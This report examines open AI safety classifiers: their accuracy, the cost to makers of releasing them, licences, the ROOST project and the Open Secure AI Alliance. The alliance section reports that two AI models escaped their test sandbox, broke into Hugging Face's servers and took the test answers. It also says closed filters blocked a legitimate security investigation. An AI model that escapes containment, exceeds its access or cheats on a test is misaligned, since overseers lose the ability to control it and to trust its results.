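Fine-tuning helps much more when the product's content is very different from chat. *BraveGuard* (2026) reports that existing classifiers judged only 38.8 percent of records from computer-using agents correctly, mostly because they missed unsafe ones. Versions of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard fine-tuned on such records averaged 82.4 percent. The best of them also reached 86.4 percent on a test from a different source, so it had not just learned the quirks of its training set.

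This training can still work well when some labels are wrong. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) corrupted labels at random when training a model with 395 million parameters, and F1 fell by only about 0.8 points for every 10 percent of labels corrupted. But if labellers consistently misread a rule, the classifier will learn their mistake.

A product that must run without a graphics card can use a small model distilled from a large classifier. Cruz Filho and colleagues distilled one from Llama Guard 3 and needed a graphics card only for the labelling, which took 7.9 hours on a modest card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

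| Classifier | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Typical time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | not measured |
| Small language model | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms (compressed) |
| DistilBERT, a text encoder | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |

The accuracy and speed figures for the small language model come from different versions of it. Compressing the model to run on an ordinary processor lowered its average F1 across harm categories from 0.503 to 0.467. DistilBERT is faster and catches more harmful prompts, but it would raise too many false alarms in a product where such prompts are rare, unless the developer raised its threshold or added a second check.

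The team gave extra weight to the rare harm categories because about two thirds of the labelled prompts were safe. This mattered much more than its other training choices. When the team removed the weighting from one of its smallest models, recall fell from 49 to 26 percent.

All three classifiers in the table missed roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts. They did especially badly on harmful advice, where the F1 was about 0.20 for both Llama Guard 3 and models a small fraction of its size. Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the category is badly defined, because such advice often reads like ordinary guidance. A company that sells medical or legal chatbots would need to rewrite that definition and relabel the examples before training its own small classifier.

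## What releasing a classifier costs its maker

Releasing a classifier costs its maker something if the company ends up with fewer customers, less revenue or a smaller technical lead than it would have had otherwise. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so the evidence is indirect. There are five channels through which a release could do this damage:

- **Lost sales.** Customers who would have paid the maker for moderation use the free classifier instead.
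- **Money saved by rivals.** A competing AI company avoids the expense of building its own classifier.
- **Exposed methods or data.** The release reveals how the maker trains its models or what data it holds.
- **An exposed base model.** The weights give away the language model from which the maker built the classifier.
- **Exposed policies.** The release reveals the internal rules the maker applies to its own products.

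### Lost sales

Releasing a classifier can cost its maker only the sales it would otherwise have made. OpenAI has offered its moderation endpoint for free since 2022, so a developer who switches to gpt-oss-safeguard costs it no moderation revenue. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it has few such sales to lose. Google could lose more because its cloud business sells text moderation.

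Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* lists Checkstep, Hive, Microsoft and Amazon as established sellers of content moderation. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral came from other companies. If free classifiers are taking sales from anyone, it is probably from these sellers.

Free review software may already be taking sales from commercial vendors. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes a small messaging platform, Kyodo, that pays $260 a month to run Coop. That is 60 percent less than the alternatives, which implies they would have cost about $650 a month. If Kyodo would otherwise have bought a commercial product, the vendor lost that sale, while the AI companies whose free detection tools connect to Coop lost nothing.

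### What security companies paid for filter start-ups

Large security companies bought start-ups selling AI filters after Meta released Llama Guard, a free classifier, in December 2023. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight purchases over 18 months, up to the autumn of 2025. This suggests that free classifiers have not destroyed the demand for paid ones.

| Buyer | Start-up | Price | What the buyer wanted |
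|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | A new AI security product line |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million (estimate) | Checks on AI models |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Control over how companies use AI |
| Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Filters for language models and agents |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Detection of attacks on AI systems |
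| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Monitoring of employees' AI use |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Filters around running models |
| Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million | Assessment of AI-related risks |

These prices add up to more than $2.5 billion, but several are uncertain. Check Point reported paying about $190 million in net cash for Lakera, well below the $300 million in the table. Net cash usually excludes the acquired company's own cash and can exclude shares and later payments, so both figures could be right. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025) attributes the price for Pangea to a *Wall Street Journal* report.

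The buying continued in 2026, when security vendors spent much of the year bringing AI tools in-house (Palmer, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, 2026). In August, Anaconda, which sells software for data scientists, bought Enkrypt AI for its security and compliance tools (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026).

Investors are also still funding new companies. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 3 September that HiddenLayer would spend the money on protecting AI coding agents. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026), published the same day, described a product that checks an agent's plug-ins and tool connections for malicious instructions and excessive permissions. A text classifier such as Llama Guard cannot check permissions,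 so some of the paid market has moved to jobs that the free models don't do.

These deals are good evidence that paid and free filters can coexist, but weaker evidence about the companies that give classifiers away. None of the eight start-ups belonged to one of those companies, and the buyers paid for much more than a classifier. Forrester describes vendors racing to hire specialists and get products to market sooner, partly because each feared being the only one without an AI security product.

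A sale can also be a sign of weakness. Forrester suggests that small vendors were glad to join larger companies because customers' budgets were tight and countries had different rules about where software and staff must be located. Free classifiers may have added to that pressure, although Forrester does not mention them.

### How much a rival saves

The computing needed to train a classifier is cheap. Astroware trained its smaller HaloGuard model in eight hours on two H100 processors, or 16 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, that comes to $48.

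For ShieldGemma, three people labelled each of 15,000 texts, making 45,000 judgements. If each judgement cost 50 cents, the labels would cost $22,500. Salaries probably cost more, since a classifier can occupy a team of researchers for months. Even if the whole project cost $2 million, a rival that downloaded the classifier would save only 1 percent of the cost of a $200 million language model.

Running the classifier is the larger expense. A rival could download gpt-oss-safeguard for free, but to use it as heavily as OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner, it would have to pay for the processors itself.

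Each release also saves rivals less than the one before. Llama Guard had already given every company a reasonable filter for free, so Google's release of ShieldGemma saved a rival only the cost of making up the difference between the two. Mistral's release in August 2026 saved rivals even less, because developers could already choose from several good classifiers. Meta took the greatest risk on this count because it released its classifier first.

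A competitor could also use Qwen3Guard as a training reward for its main model. But WildGuard or Llama Guard could do the same job, so Alibaba gave competitors little they couldn't get elsewhere.

### What the weights give away

Exposing the base model could harm a classifier's maker the most, and the makers of open classifiers avoided this by building on models that anyone could already download. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of the classifiers they built from GPT-4o and Claude, which suggests that they take the risk of exposing a private base model seriously, though it does not show how much they would lose.

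Training data may be the most valuable part of a filter. In *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition*, Purushotham (2025), the head of Citi Ventures, attributed the start-up's lead to its proprietary training data, which he called a moat. Citi Ventures had invested in Lakera, so he had reasons to praise it, but Check Point paid about $190 million for the company.

Open releases seldom include data of this kind. OpenAI withheld the training set for gpt-oss-safeguard, and Mistral trained Shieldstral mostly on open datasets. Mistral did publicly describe its training recipe, which is probably the most useful part of the release for competitors.

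Astroware rebuilt Anthropic's classifiers without the weights, which shows that withholding weights does little to protect a method Anthropic has already explained. Astroware builds its filters on other companies' public models, so we cannot infer from its success what a direct competitor to Claude would gain.

Internal policies are the easiest thing to protect. Developers supply their own policy when they run gpt-oss-safeguard, so OpenAI could test the model with its internal safety policies without releasing them. Meta's early Llama Guard revealed more, because its training labels reflected Meta's decisions on borderline cases. Later versions used a hazard taxonomy from MLCommons, so sharing that list did not disclose a Meta secret.

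A competitor would probably gain little from learning where another company draws the line on harassment. People trying to get past the filter would have more use for that information, so disclosing it is mainly a security problem.

### What the licences hold back

Meta's early licences addressed two of these channels. Under the Llama 2 Community License, which covered the first Llama Guard, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for permission. Few companies are that large, and most compete with Meta. The licence also barred anyone from using the model or its outputs to improve another large language model, so a rival could filter its chatbot with Llama Guard but could not use the classifier's outputs to train the chatbot.

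Google's Gemma terms, which cover ShieldGemma, restrict uses more than users. Apache 2.0 has neither kind of restriction.

| Licence | Classifier | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Community License | First Llama Guard | Very large companies need Meta's permission; no use of outputs to improve other language models; an acceptable-use policy applies |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Very large companies still need permission; developers may train other models on outputs, but if they distribute such a model its name must begin with "Llama" |
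| Gemma Terms of Use | ShieldGemma | A list of prohibited uses, which developers must pass on to anyone who receives the model; Google reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the terms |
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral | Developers must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files; they get no right to the maker's trademarks |

Apache 2.0 lets a direct competitor change the classifier, put it in a paid product, and keep the changed version private. By choosing this licence, OpenAI and Mistral gave up the legal protection that Meta had kept. Their choice is consistent with expecting little harm. They may also have accepted some harm in return for wider use, since lawyers at large companies approve a familiar licence more easily.

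None of these licences can stop rivals from using what they learn from a release. If an engineer at a rival company learns from Llama Guard how to write a taxonomy into a prompt, a ban on using the model's outputs doesn't prevent them from using that technique.

### What makers gain

A free classifier can lead developers to its maker's other products. A team that has set up its servers to run ShieldGemma can run an ordinary Gemma model with few changes. The token-by-token version of Qwen3Guard is easiest to use with Qwen models because it splits text the same way they do. Mistral sells Forge, a service for training and aligning custom models, which a company might buy if it outgrows Shieldstral. These gains are hard to measure because developers can download the weights without paying or telling the maker how they use them.

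The benefit of outside testing is easier to see. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as a research preview to get feedback and improve its performance. It worked with ROOST for months beforehand to find out what developers needed, and the early testers included Discord, the AI consultancy Tomoro and SafetyKit. These organisations handle content that may rarely appear in OpenAI's own products, such as arguments between players in a game. OpenAI can also use what it learns to improve its private Safety Reasoner.

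Publishing can help or hurt a company's reputation. ROOST describes the problem that stopped companies from publishing model cards for child-safety classifiers as a "tragedy of first movers." Testing these classifiers is difficult, the law limits who can hold the images, and the first company to publish invites comparison with competitors that have disclosed nothing. OpenAI published first, in November 2026. Its card revealed the classifier's weakness on images of Black children, while any similar weaknesses in competing classifiers remained undisclosed.

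A maker whose tools are widely used can also influence how other companies work. ROOST's Coop connects to OpenAI's and Google's free detection tools, so a small platform that installs Coop will probably try those first. Coop also has space for a model card for each outside tool, and leaves the fields empty if the maker has not published one. This design benefits companies that already publish cards and puts some pressure on the others to do the same.

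### ROOST: sharing the cost of common tools

ROOST grew out of a problem with depending on a paid supplier. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned other companies' content for abuse, harassment and spam. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) reports that Twitter cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase. Discord, one of those customers, had to build its own system from scratch.

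Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, noticed that Snap, Reddit and others had already built the same things privately. Engineers told ROOST's founders that when they changed jobs they often had to build the same safety tool again, and that they sometimes moved to other work before finishing it.

ROOST launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. Its *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, several foundations and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, among the founding partners. Together with other donors, they provided more than $27 million for the first four years, or about $7 million a year. Split equally among the nine founding partners alone, that would be about $750,000 a year each, which is very little for a company the size of Google.

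The partners contribute software as well as money. Roblox provided an open model that detects abuse, racism and sexual content in audio. Discord released Osprey, a system for applying rules to large amounts of activity, and Bluesky and Matrix now use it too. ROOST lets each platform set its own content rules, so its members can share software without agreeing on policy or revealing their internal policies.

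This arrangement suits companies that do not compete on the shared tool. People probably do not choose between Discord and Roblox by comparing the screens their moderators use, so the two companies can split the cost without either losing an advantage. The arrangement suits OpenAI and Google less well, because their business customers ask how safe their models are. But they can share the tools that surround a classifier while each keeps its best classifier private.

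ROOST has also made a paid product free. In July 2025 it bought the technology of Cove, a start-up whose hosted moderation service had customers such as Notion. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) explains that the team spent months rebuilding the software as Coop, which organisations can run themselves. ROOST released an early version in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June. An unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users told ROOST that switching to Coop had cut its safety team's costs by about 95 percent. That saving came from review software, which handles content after a classifier flags it.

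Cove's founders and investors accepted this outcome, and donors paid for it. Other vendors of review software now compete with a free product, which they did not agree to. Open safety tools can therefore have commercial costs that do not appear in the accounts of OpenAI or Google.

Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among ROOST's partners at launch. Coop still uses Meta's open-source system for matching known images, so a company can contribute to the shared tools without joining the organisation that maintains them.

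### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance began on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed an accident. During an internal test of hacking ability, two of its models had escaped their isolated environment, broken into Hugging Face's servers and taken the test answers.

Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with closed AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. Keeping the filters closed lost the providers a legitimate user, since the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and Hugging Face could not adjust them.

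NVIDIA organised the alliance to build open security tools for AI agents. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 organisations on the first day, including Microsoft, Cisco, IBM and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon are not on the list.

A week later, SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that Amazon had joined and was contributing a language for writing access rules and a toolkit for building agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still absent. The members also proposed a confidential system for reporting AI security incidents and near misses, so that the alliance could warn those affected and identify recurring failures. The alliance is now a Linux Foundation project open to companies, researchers and governments, according to its *AI security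 has to be built in the open*.

It is unclear why the largest AI developers stayed out of the alliance, as Muncaster (2026) reported at the time in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. One possible reason is that the alliance asks governments not to impose broad restrictions on open frontier models. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the three companies most identified with closed models. This does not explain Meta's absence, since Meta had signed an open letter in favour of open weights the week before.

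Membership in the alliance is a poor guide to which companies share classifiers. OpenAI and Google did not join, but both have released classifiers and fund ROOST. Of the five companies behind the main open classifiers, only Mistral is on the alliance's published member list. Mistral linked the Shieldstral release to its membership, though most of the alliance's tools do other jobs, such as verifying an agent's identity or scanning software for flaws.

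The members have commercial reasons for joining. NVIDIA sells the processors on which companies run open models, so it benefits whichever model they choose. Six of the eight buyers on Forrester's list are members: Palo Alto Networks, Cisco, Check Point, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and F5. These companies spent about $2 billion on AI-security start-ups and then joined a group that gives security tools away. Palo Alto Networks contributed two tools for protecting agents while continuing to sell its own platform. It evidently expects customers to pay for support, integration and a complete product even when some parts are free.

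This has happened before in computer security. The intrusion detector Snort has been free since the late 1990s, but its creator founded a company around it, Sourcefire, which Cisco bought for $2.7 billion in 2013.

Influence over regulation is another likely motive. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Muncaster that many of the new initiatives aim to set industry standards before governments pass laws. A company that helps write a standard can make sure its own products meet it. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 doubted that the alliance would have its intended effect, because anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can remove its safety controls. The same objection applies to open classifiers, which help developers who want to filter content but do not prevent others from running models without a filter.

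### Why continued releases do not prove a low cost

Companies have kept releasing classifiers since 2023, but this doesn't show that releasing them is free, because companies choose which ones to release. Suppose a company has ten classifiers that would cost it 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 million dollars to release. If each release brings a gain worth $2.5 million, the company will release the three cheapest, at an average cost of $1 million. The average for all ten is $4.5 million. An outsider who looked only at the three releases would underestimate the cost of sharing classifiers in general, and even those three were not all free.

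OpenAI's behaviour fits this pattern. It released gpt-oss-safeguard but kept the more accurate Safety Reasoner private. OpenAI might have lost more by releasing Safety Reasoner too, or it may simply have seen no reason to publish a model built for its own products.

Repeated releases by the same company are better evidence, because by then the company has seen what happened the first time. Meta released four generations of Llama Guard between December 2023 and April 2025, and it probably would not have published the last three if the first had done noticeable damage. It has apparently stopped since, but it also moved its model development to another family in that period, so the end of the series is not good evidence that the releases hurt Meta.

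Company accounts would be unlikely to show whether releasing a classifier reduces sales. Alphabet reports Google Cloud's revenue as a single figure, and Meta reports advertising revenue across all its apps together. A few million dollars of lost moderation sales would not be visible in either. OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard covers the model's accuracy and the computing power it needs but not its effect on sales, and companies rarely discuss possible losses when they launch a product.

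The strongest filters, such as those for biological weapons, remain private. Competition could explain this, but so could the security risk of giving attackers their own copy, or the fact that an activation probe works only with the model whose activations it reads.

OpenAI has let other AI companies use its classifier for child abuse images, which it would be reluctant to do if competition were its main reason for keeping the weights private. Early users included fal and invideo AI, whose customers generate images or video with AI, as ChatGPT's users do. The law and the sensitivity of the material are enough to explain why OpenAI doesn't release the weights.

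Competition plays some part elsewhere, since Anthropic has withheld one model's architecture for commercial reasons. A biology filter built from a public base model and public data would expose no private model, so it would help separate competition from security as explanations. If companies still refused to release one, security would be the more likely reason.
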